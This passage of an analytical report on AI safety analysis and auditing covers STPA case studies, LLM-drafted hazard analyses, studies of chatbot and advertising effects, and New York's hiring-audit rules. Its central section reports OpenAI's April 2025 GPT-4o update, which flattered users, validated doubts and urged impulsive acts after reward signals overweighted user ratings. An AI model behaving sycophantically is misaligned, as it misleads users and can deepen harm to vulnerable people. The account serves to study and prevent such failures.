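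The kinds overlap. A doctor who hears a false alarm sees a malfunction, but the cause may be that the developers chose poor measurements because nobody consulted a doctor in time. An investigator who stops at "malfunction" will blame the model for a decision that people made.

### The insulin pump

In the Canadian project, a reinforcement-learning agent, an algorithm that learns from rewards and penalties, uses a sensor's readings of the patient's glucose to decide how much insulin the pump delivers and when. No person approves the dose. The project has a social purpose as well as a medical one. Clinical trials often exclude people with several illnesses and people from minority groups, so standard doses suit them less well. An agent that adapts to each patient might serve them better.

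The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions in the pump's operation, and none of them directly concerned a social or ethical risk. We can't conclude much from this about whether the pump poses such risks, because the analysts started from only two hazards, a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small. They could therefore find only ways to get the dose wrong.

Their list of losses includes quality of life, which they took to cover a patient's autonomy, and their diagram shows no direct way for the patient to send feedback to the agent or the pump. If they had added a hazard such as "the patient cannot stop or correct a dose", the same procedure would have led them to ask who could override the agent, which is an ethical question as well as a technical one.

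Social risks did appear when the analysts looked at how developers design the agent. If the simulated patients used to train the agent leave out some groups, it may learn doses that don't work for them, and the project would repeat the problem with clinical trials that it was meant to correct. In a third analysis, of the pump's use in patient care, they noted that physicians might prescribe it to unsuitable patients or withhold it from people who would benefit. An auditor who examined only the working pump would have missed both problems.

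### Access and disagreement

Rismani and colleagues chose their cases partly because they could work closely with the development teams. For the pump, the lead author met regularly from February to August 2023 with two specialists in reinforcement learning, one of whom was developing algorithms for insulin. The results therefore show what the method can do when developers cooperate, and a regulator in a dispute with a vendor can't count on that cooperation.

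Jatho and colleagues had much less help. They had no direct access to the drug-misuse score or its data, so they worked from operating manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal texts and published research. For a second case, police face recognition, they used patents, government testimony and technical documentation, and had limited access to test the system. They still found a serious mismatch in the drug-misuse case. States adopted the scores to prevent overdose deaths, but the scores are designed to reduce drug diversion, the illegal supply or misuse of prescription drugs. A patient who cannot get a prescription may turn to something more dangerous.

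Nationally, diversion fell while overdose deaths rose. That fits the worry but does not show that the scores caused any deaths, since much else changed in the same years. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had already identified the mismatch, but add that the earlier work took substantial effort, whereas the issue came up in the first steps of STPA. However, they drew on recent research about these systems, so they may have known where to look. The case is good evidence that outsiders can build a useful account from public documents, but weaker evidence that they would find something new.

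We don't know how much two analysts would disagree. In the PHASE study, the lead author carried out the analyses with comments from colleagues and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. No second analyst repeated the analyses independently. The study recommends that several people, preferably with different backgrounds, analyse the same product and compare lists. Jatho and colleagues consider STPA more dependent on the experts who take part than conventional safety analysis, and report that having a sociologist on the first team helped in both cases.

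No one could compare the medical results with incident reports either, the way Shebl and colleagues did for hospital antibiotics, because neither product was in ordinary use. If the Dutch hospital switches its alarm on, it could keep the list of 33 unsafe control actions and count how many later incidents match one of them.

### What it costs, and who does it

The time an analysis takes depends heavily on how thorough the analysts want to be. The slide deck *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a small analysis of a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, roughly 50 working hours in total. The presenters considered the result accurate but not exhaustive.

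The most striking claim about benefits is still the one from Google's trial, that STPA would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In the AI literature, that figure comes from a later paper's account of a 2021 pilot by Falzone and Thomas. Holthaus, a technical writer at Google who describes its STPA training at length, reports "increasing success" but doesn't say how many outages were prevented or how many hours were spent. A company deciding whether to pay for STPA would need both numbers, ideally for several projects, including some where STPA found nothing.

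Persuading people to do the work has been difficult. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in mid-2022. The participants assessed or managed the social and ethical risks of AI, and were asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The researchers concluded that both methods could usefully structure this work but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Only two of the 30 were engineers, and participants were giving first impressions rather than reporting on experience with the methods.

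Google's later experience supports the warning. Registration for its first three-day STPA workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it but did not then try the method on their own systems, according to Holthaus. Google has since produced 30- and 60-minute tutorials and begun building a self-paced course for staff. By contrast, one experienced Google engineer has used STPA and a related method on dozens of systems over five years, according to a speaker's biography in *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). A company that wants regular analyses may do better to employ a few such specialists than to train everyone.

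### Letting a language model write the first draft

Language models can now produce much of the paperwork. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups with a stake in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through the losses took the model a few minutes and cost less than $2. With a person supervising, the model then merged the hazards into 50. The researchers said they would not have anticipated one of them, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions.

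The researchers then picked three hazards to work on: weak personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They left out the one that could get a hiker killed. The choice may mean little, since their aim was to illustrate a method, but it shows that someone still has to decide which of 50 hazards matter, and a longer list makes that harder.

The later steps were more useful. The team had planned a dashboard to monitor the app, but the analysis showed that nothing in the plan ensured anyone would look at it. Warning signs had gone unwatched in a similar way in Google's outage. The team proposed automatic alerts, a process for filtering out false alarms, and a monthly check-in with the operator. Hong and colleagues warn that developers may rely on the model too much, and that those without safety training may produce superficial analyses.

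A model that drafts a safety analysis can also invent a safety standard, skip a question or write a requirement too vague to test. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool to catch such errors. It works as follows:

1. The language model drafts the losses, the hazards and the control structure.
2. Ordinary software creates an empty slot for every control action and each of the four ways it can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply.
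3. Eight automatic checks look for faults such as vague wording, overconfidence and unverified standards.
4. If the user wants a second opinion, other models analyse the same system and the tool compares their answers.
5. The tool refuses to produce a PDF or send an email while errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason.

The researchers also gave the model 21 written rules, such as not to invent standards. In a test of these rules with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the share that the model handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. The researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide, so an outside test might show a smaller gain.

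The comparison between models overstates disagreement, so an engineer may be misled when two models describe the same hazard in different words. An early version reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. The current version matches items by shared words and still misses many paraphrases. When items were compared by meaning instead, agreement rates were 43 to 61 percentage points higher.

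Five models from 2024 and 2025 each analysed an automatic car brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Repeated runs of the same model mostly gave similar totals, so most of the difference comes from the choice of model. It is unclear which total is better, because no practising safety engineers have scored the results. The extra 138 could be real dangers, repetitions or trivia.

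The slots cover every control action in the diagram, but they don't guarantee that the diagram is complete, because the model draws it without slots. If the model left hospital management out of the sepsis case, as the human analysts did, the tool could fill every slot, pass all eight checks and export a report that doesn't address who made the alarm compulsory.

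## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025: a fault in the release process

The harms in the sepsis and insulin cases were hypothetical, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to explain a real failure. It had updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning answers that win the user's approval but are less accurate or work against the user's interests. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

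OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said little more than that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the first post "relatively thin" and later compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

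A New York Times investigation later provided a partial check on both posts. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

### What changed in training

OpenAI starts from a base model and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

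The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A small change in the weights can do this. In the invented example below, the main reward scores a candid answer to a user's bad business plan slightly higher than a flattering one, while users prefer the flattering one.

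| Answer | Main reward | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Training favours the candid answer until the ratings count for more than a third of the total, and then it favours flattery. The model can therefore learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI has not published the actual weights it used in that total.

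### What the tests showed

Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get a new version and the company compares the results. A version that staff called HH won. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

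The results of the offline tests, which staff run before any user sees the model, also looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

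The exception was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which expert testers on its staff chat with each new model and judge whether it behaves as it should. Some of these testers reported that HH felt slightly off.

The A/B test provided little independent confirmation of the training because it relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that users liked, and the test measured the same preference. If users gave flattery a thumbs-up in the training data, they would probably favor it in the test too.

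OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the trial users had responded well. Neither account names the person who made the final decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally chooses which ChatGPT features go into production. But Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and makes its other allegations "upon information and belief".

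The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### Who controlled what

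In an STPA diagram of the release, OpenAI's managers would be at the top. They set the goals for an update and decide whether to launch it. Below them would be the training team, which chooses the reward signals and their weights, then the model, and then the users.

Users' ratings go to the training team as a reward signal and to managers as a trial result. Managers also see offline scores and testers' impressions, but public complaints arrive only after a launch. OpenAI lacked another important source of feedback because its investigators, who looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. A user who grew more delusional and came back every day would have improved the figures managers saw.

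Launching HH was an unsafe control action. The table lists that decision and four earlier ones that shaped it.

| Decision | What OpenAI did | What might have stopped the release | Could outsiders see it at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rewards | Added user ratings and combined them with other changes | Checking the combination for flattery | No |
| Choosing the tests | Ran no test for sycophancy | A test that blocked the launch if the model failed | In part: the rule against sycophancy was public, the gap in testing was not |
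| Designing the user trial | Counted ratings, preferences and usage | Asking experts to read a sample of the conversations | No |
| Using the expert testers | Treated their doubts as advice | Letting them delay a launch | No |
| Deciding on the launch | Went ahead on the strength of the numbers | Waiting | Only the result |

Only changing the final decision would certainly have kept HH from the public. A sycophancy test might not have been enough, because OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress rather than to block launches. Staff could have recorded a bad sycophancy score and launched anyway.

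Outsiders could see very little before 24 April. They could read the Model Spec and know that a researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021. After the launch they could see the fault itself, and anyone with a ChatGPT account could have tested for it that weekend. The day before the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly went against the company's own rules, which had a whole section on sycophancy.

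Black-box access was therefore enough to find this fault, and the public found it before any auditor did. Evidence about the release process explained why the company released a flattering model despite its rule against flattery.

### How ratings can breed flattery

When people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and a company trains on those ratings, the next version will agree more. If users keep rating agreement highly, each round of training will reinforce this tendency unless another reward counteracts it.

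In one experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people's reactions to flattering and non-flattering answers about their disputes with others. Flattery raised people's ratings of how right they were by about 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4. It also raised their ratings of the answers' quality by 0.6 points and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.8.

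Flattery had a smaller effect on the likelihood of returning when the chatbot also wrote in a humanlike style, raising it by only about 0.2 points. In another experiment, the effects on rightness and repair were roughly half as large or less, at 1.0 and 0.5 points. All of these figures describe what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

The people whom flattery had made more stubborn thought they had received better answers, so a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings would have counted the harmful answers as good ones.

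Ratings can also affect a product without being part of the reward. OpenAI chose HH from several candidates partly because people liked it and came back. A company that always picks the version with the best return rate may select for flattery even if it never trains on thumbs-up ratings.

OpenAI's posts describe one turn of this loop and do not show that flattery grew from version to version. But the problem may have started before HH, since Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored when it withdrew HH. OpenAI had described GG as more balanced, which may well be true compared with HH. The rollback still left GG's own increase in flattery in place, because OpenAI wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

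### Reading a company's account of its own mistake

OpenAI's second post is unusually frank, and in it the company calls one of its decisions wrong. But OpenAI chose which facts to include, and the employees' account differs on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

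Both statements could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it in a formal review. It matters whether the team had identified sycophancy before the launch, because ignoring a named fault is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague sense that something is off. Dated messages from the channel would show what the team knew by then and whom it told.

OpenAI also described the cause with less certainty than the Times did. OpenAI offered an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part". The Times reported that staff examined the ingredients of HH and found that the cause was too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI could test this by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and measuring the flattery, but an outsider with only the documents could not.

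Hindsight bias is another difficulty, because people who know the outcome tend to think the warnings were clearer than they were. "Slightly off" now sounds alarming, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and the testers may have had doubts about others that caused no trouble. If they felt uneasy about every update, managers could learn very little from their unease about HH. To judge the warning fairly, reviewers would need to collect the testers' notes on all the updates and count how often they raised doubts and how often those doubts proved justified.

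The same caution applies to an earlier sign. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The head of a product with hundreds of millions of users presumably gets many strange emails, so these may have looked less ominous then than they do now.

Neither account explains what happened inside the model. HH praised bad ideas, validated doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. It may have learned one general tendency to please, or several separate habits that training strengthened together. If the habits are separate, a fix for the praise might not stop the model from encouraging impulsive acts. Researchers would have to study the model's internals, or at least test many versions of it, to find out which it learned.

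### New rules and an unpopular replacement

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. These promises address most of the decisions in the table. Outsiders can check the announcements, but they would need internal records to learn whether a tester's doubts have since delayed a launch.

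The company said in its first post that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead of short-term feedback. It did not promise to stop rewarding the model for pleasing users. The change helps if people tire of flattery, but some may enjoy it for months.

What happened to GPT-4o suggests this is a real possibility. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to OpenAI (2026), the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, who said they preferred its warmth and conversational style, and used their feedback to shape the next two models. A chatbot can be warm without flattering people or always agreeing with them. But customers were again pushing OpenAI towards the style they liked, this time through complaints rather than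 ratings.

Managers felt that pull too. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of these users built their own versions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that developers can still use the model through the company's programming interface.

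### What the courts may bring out

The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern much more than the few days in April. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH was released, and took his own life in April. His parents sued in August. In February 2026 a Californian court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The litigation was still at an early stage in August 2026, when the judge approved the team of lawyers who will lead it (MLex, 2026).

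In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, asking about sycophancy and the company's methods for keeping users engaged, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", Fortune (2026) reported. In October, eight states sued the company. They cite the sycophancy of some OpenAI models as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and make them dependent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

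That allegation conflicts with OpenAI's account of April 2025, in which badly balanced rewards accidentally made the model flattering. The published evidence fits either version, because a company that wants users to return daily might choose HH without realising why people kept coming back, or might know and not mind. The Slack channel, the user trial figures and the notes of the launch decision could show which version is right. OpenAI has published none of them, but a court can order it to hand them over.

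## Targeted advertising and chatbot use: studying users and system together

OpenAI's trial of its April 2025 update measured whether people liked the new version and came back to it, but not whether using it changed them. To learn that, researchers have to study the users as well as the product.

An ordinary algorithm audit varies what goes into a system and records what comes out. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) cites an audit of Google Search in which Black-sounding names were more likely than white-sounding ones to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. The audit exposed a bias but couldn't show what people came to believe after seeing the advertisements. Lam and colleagues therefore add a user audit, in which the auditor varies what people see and records how they respond, and they call the combination of the two a sociotechnical audit.

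Companies' A/B tests are similar, but Lam and colleagues say they differ mainly in purpose. A company wants to know which version does better on a measure it has chosen, whereas an auditor wants to hold the company to account and usually works without inside access. Auditors can't run user audits on some systems. For example, nobody could ethically ask judges to sentence real defendants using several versions of a risk score to see how the sentences changed.

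### Swapping people's advertisements

Advertisers collect personal data on the premise that personalised ads work better. Lam and colleagues tested this with Intervenr, a tool they built from a website and a Chrome extension. The extension records the ads that load on a participant's screen and can replace them. The researchers needed no access to a targeting model, and the ads came from many companies' systems, so there was no single model to inspect.

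The researchers screened 5,600 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants, and 1,310 signed up. From these they chose 600, including everyone who did not identify as white. Of those chosen, 402 completed the set-up and 244 finished the study. Participants earned $10 for each of three stages.

In the first week, the extension only recorded. In the second, it replaced each participant's ads with ones it had collected from a randomly chosen partner, which were realistic but targeted at someone else. After each week, participants rated a sample of ads from 1 to 7 on how much the ads interested them and how well the ads represented them, and said which ones they remembered. The extension also counted views and clicks.

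| Measure | Week 1: own ads | Week 2: partner's ads |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the week's ads (1–7) | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling represented by them (1–7) | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| Share of seen ads that participants remembered | 40.9% | 43.0% |
| Share of unseen ads that they wrongly remembered | 20.8% | 27.4% |

Targeting worked, though people felt close to neutral about their own ads (neutral is 4 on this scale). They clicked on fewer than one in a thousand of the ads they viewed.

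The first survey, taken before the swap began, had also included some of the partner's ads. By the end of the second week, participants' interest in their partner's ads had risen by an average of 16.9%, and their feeling of being represented by those ads had risen by 17.7%. Ratings of their own ads barely changed.

Inspecting the targeting model could not have shown this. Its weights might reveal which ads it selects for whom and what click rate it predicts, but not how someone would feel after a week of ads selected for a stranger. Some of the apparent advantage of targeting may come from people growing used to the kinds of ads they see repeatedly. If so, the case for collecting so much personal data is weaker than it looks.

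The evidence that targeted ads do better is fairly strong. Participants rated their own and their partner's ads in the same survey, so changes between the weeks can't explain the gap in ratings. The evidence that people got used to their partner's ads is weaker. The researchers swapped everyone's ads, so they had no comparison group to show whether the ratings would have risen anyway, for instance because people answer more generously the second time.

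The size of the change is also unclear. The paper equates the 16.9% rise with more than one point on the seven-point scale. But participants rated their interest in their partner's ads at an average of 2.93 in the second week, and a 16.9% rise to that level would be only about 0.4 points. However, participants still saw their usual ads on their phones, which may have slowed the change.

*Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), a later study of Facebook ads, included the kind of comparison group this one lacked. Its researchers asked a random half of the participants to mark a topic "See less" and the other half only to share the ads they saw.

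The swap lowered women's interest more than men's, by 1.34 points compared with 0.93. Black participants had been the most interested in their own ads, at 5.00 compared with 3.70 for white participants, and their interest also fell further. Only 30 of the participants were Black, so these figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a ban on targeting could protect everyone's privacy and still leave some groups with ads that suit them worse.

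### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, did something similar with a chatbot. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. They asked people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, or arms. The arms combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic:

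- **Way of talking:** text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and more expressive voice.
- **Topic:** anything the participant liked, a personal subject such as what they were most grateful for, or a non-personal one such as how historical events shaped technology.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. They answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life.

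The researchers also examined the chatbot's side of the conversations by having language models label more than 300,000 messages. The chatbot overlooked a user's discomfort or wish for space in about 14% of its messages with the engaging voice, compared with 3% in text.

The table gives the main differences in points on each scale, after adjustment for people's starting scores, age, gender and daily use.

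| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of open ones | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Heavier daily use (by one standard deviation) | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

These effects are small. A difference of 0.04 points in loneliness is about a twentieth of the standard deviation at the start (0.77 points), which measures how widely people's scores spread around the average.

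The bottom row, which attracts the most concern, is the one that random assignment does not support. The researchers set a five-minute minimum and let participants choose how much longer to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not correct for that. The other rows have a milder version of the same problem. People talked longer with the engaging voice (6.2 minutes a day) than by text (4.4), so comparing people with equal use does not exactly compare the randomly assigned groups.

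Across all nine arms, people became slightly less lonely over the month and also spent slightly less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the season could explain these changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Their trial can show which way of using ChatGPT leaves people better or worse off, but not whether they would be better off without it.

A different weakness of the advertising study is that events between the two weeks it compared could explain its results. It does rule out lasting differences between people, because it compared each person with themselves. The ChatGPT trial compared groups over the same period, so the season cannot explain a difference between them.

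Discussing personal topics with a chatbot can also look harmful or helpful depending on the outcome measured. In the same trial, people assigned personal topics had lower emotional dependence than those assigned open ones. But *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that their preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, while their preference for discussing them with an AI rose by 11.6%. Non-personal topics made almost no difference to these preferences.

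### Later trials

Researchers have since varied the design rather than repeating the nine arms. In the largest of these trials, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They produced five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to warm and companionable, by adjusting the internal activations of Llama, a model with public weights.

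The warm versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points out of 100, and their sense of being understood by 10, compared with the cold versions. The warm versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. They had tired of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones, much as participants in the advertising study seemed to get used to a stranger's ads. A company that tests a warm chatbot for only a few days would overestimate how much people will enjoy it later. Kirk and colleagues needed the model's internals only to control its warmth, and they found the effects by questioning people.

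Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a group with no chatbot in a three-week trial of 1,364 people. Participants who discussed personal problems with a flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral one. The participants with the flattering chatbot spent no less time with other people. This comparison is between two chatbots, so it shows an effect of flattery and not of chatbots in general.

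*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of having a chatbot at all by asking 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The researchers used a Chrome extension to block 36 web addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, and the 14-day group also met more people in person. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked family or colleagues for help.

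This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use can make people lonelier, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and may have expected a break from AI to do them good. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey.

Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier experiments, including the MIT and OpenAI trial, could only study new users. That overstates the difference, since 47% of the participants in that trial already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week.

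### Who takes part, and who sees the data

Random assignment makes the groups in a study similar to one another, but not to the public. Everyone in the advertising study was willing to let researchers record their browsing. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' trial had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

Losing people after assignment is more serious, because it can make the groups differ. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or sent too few messages, and ended up with 39% of those who enrolled. If people who felt worse with the neutral voice were more likely to quit, that voice would look better than it was. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants finished.

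All these trials were also short, and the use was mostly light. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, for about a year, but only 439 of the original 1,182 returned for the second survey. These users also chose how much to use the service, so it is hard to establish whether that use caused any changes in them.

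Researchers who record people's screens or chats need to do more than get signed consent. Intervenr let participants review everything it had collected and delete what they did not want to share, and a quarter deleted something. Chats can be far more revealing than ads. In the ChatGPT trial, OpenAI's researchers removed personal details before sending the conversations to MIT, which protected participants' privacy but meant that the company under study handled the evidence first.

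OpenAI supplied the accounts and set up the chatbots, which let the researchers change the product itself in ways that a browser extension could not. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published a finding unflattering to OpenAI, that heavy use was linked to loneliness. But OpenAI could refuse to take part in the next study, or object to an experimental condition that might embarrass it. Lam and colleagues note that auditors disagree about such partnerships because they may compromise impartiality.

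Independent researchers can depend on a company as well. While Lam and colleagues were writing up their study, Google, which sells advertising, announced changes to its Chrome browser that would restrict extensions like Intervenr.

### Donated chats and test accounts

A cheaper way to study chatbot use is to ask people for records that already exist. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) guided 300 people through requesting and donating their ChatGPT histories. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an export includes the conversations, the time and model for each message, and any ratings the user gave.

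For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers paid 36 students $10 each, or $360 in total. At $100 per person, payments to those who completed the MIT and OpenAI trial would come to about $98,000. Researchers can also collect donated conversations without the companies' cooperation. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) draws on 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek.

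Donated chats show what people and chatbots wrote to each other, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. They also don't show how users felt afterwards unless researchers add a survey. Donors also differ from other users. Of the 2,884 people eligible for a study that *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) builds on, 767 completed it and donated their history. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the most intensive Character.AI users were less likely to donate, so the logs may under-represent the people at greatest risk.

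Privacy is harder to protect when someone shares years of conversation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) assesses the risk that chat histories reveal people's health, using 202,590 conversations from which software had removed identifying details. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, donors could remove sensitive passages on their own computers before uploading anything. Neither method includes getting consent from the friends and relatives users write about.

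Test accounts avoid the privacy problem because they have no real user. Researchers create accounts, often called sock puppets, that differ in only one respect. Using AdFisher, a tool described by Lam and colleagues, researchers found that Google showed more ads for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as male. Since the accounts otherwise behaved alike, this is good evidence that the registered gender made the difference. The testers who got the Kumma bear to discuss matches and sex used a looser version of this method, playing the part of a user.

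Researchers have to invent a test account's behaviour, which may not resemble that of any real person. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok's advertising and its profiling of minors, lists two other weaknesses of current algorithm audits: their results are hard to reproduce and can quickly go out of date. Test accounts also cannot show what happens to people, such as whether they become lonely or lose a job. AdFisher could show that Google's ads treated men and women differently, but an auditor would need an employer's own records to find out whom it then hired.

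## Hiring in Barcelona and New York: auditing the tool or the whole process

Employers and job agencies often record who applied, who got through each round and who got the job. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain hiring software to publish statistics drawn from such records. In Barcelona, a public job agency gave an auditor five years of its records, and she examined every step from an employer's vacancy to the final choice. Her figures only partly support her conclusion that the Barcelona system would have passed a New York-style audit even though it shortlisted women less often than men for many of the better jobs.

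### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, which are software that scores, ranks or selects people for a job or a promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use one only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have been notified. The law requires at least 10 business days' notice (New York City, 2021).

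The auditor must be independent and must report how each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two fares when employers use the tool. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants that the tool moves forward. If it gives scores, the auditor reports the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then compares each group with the one that did best:

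Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest group's rate

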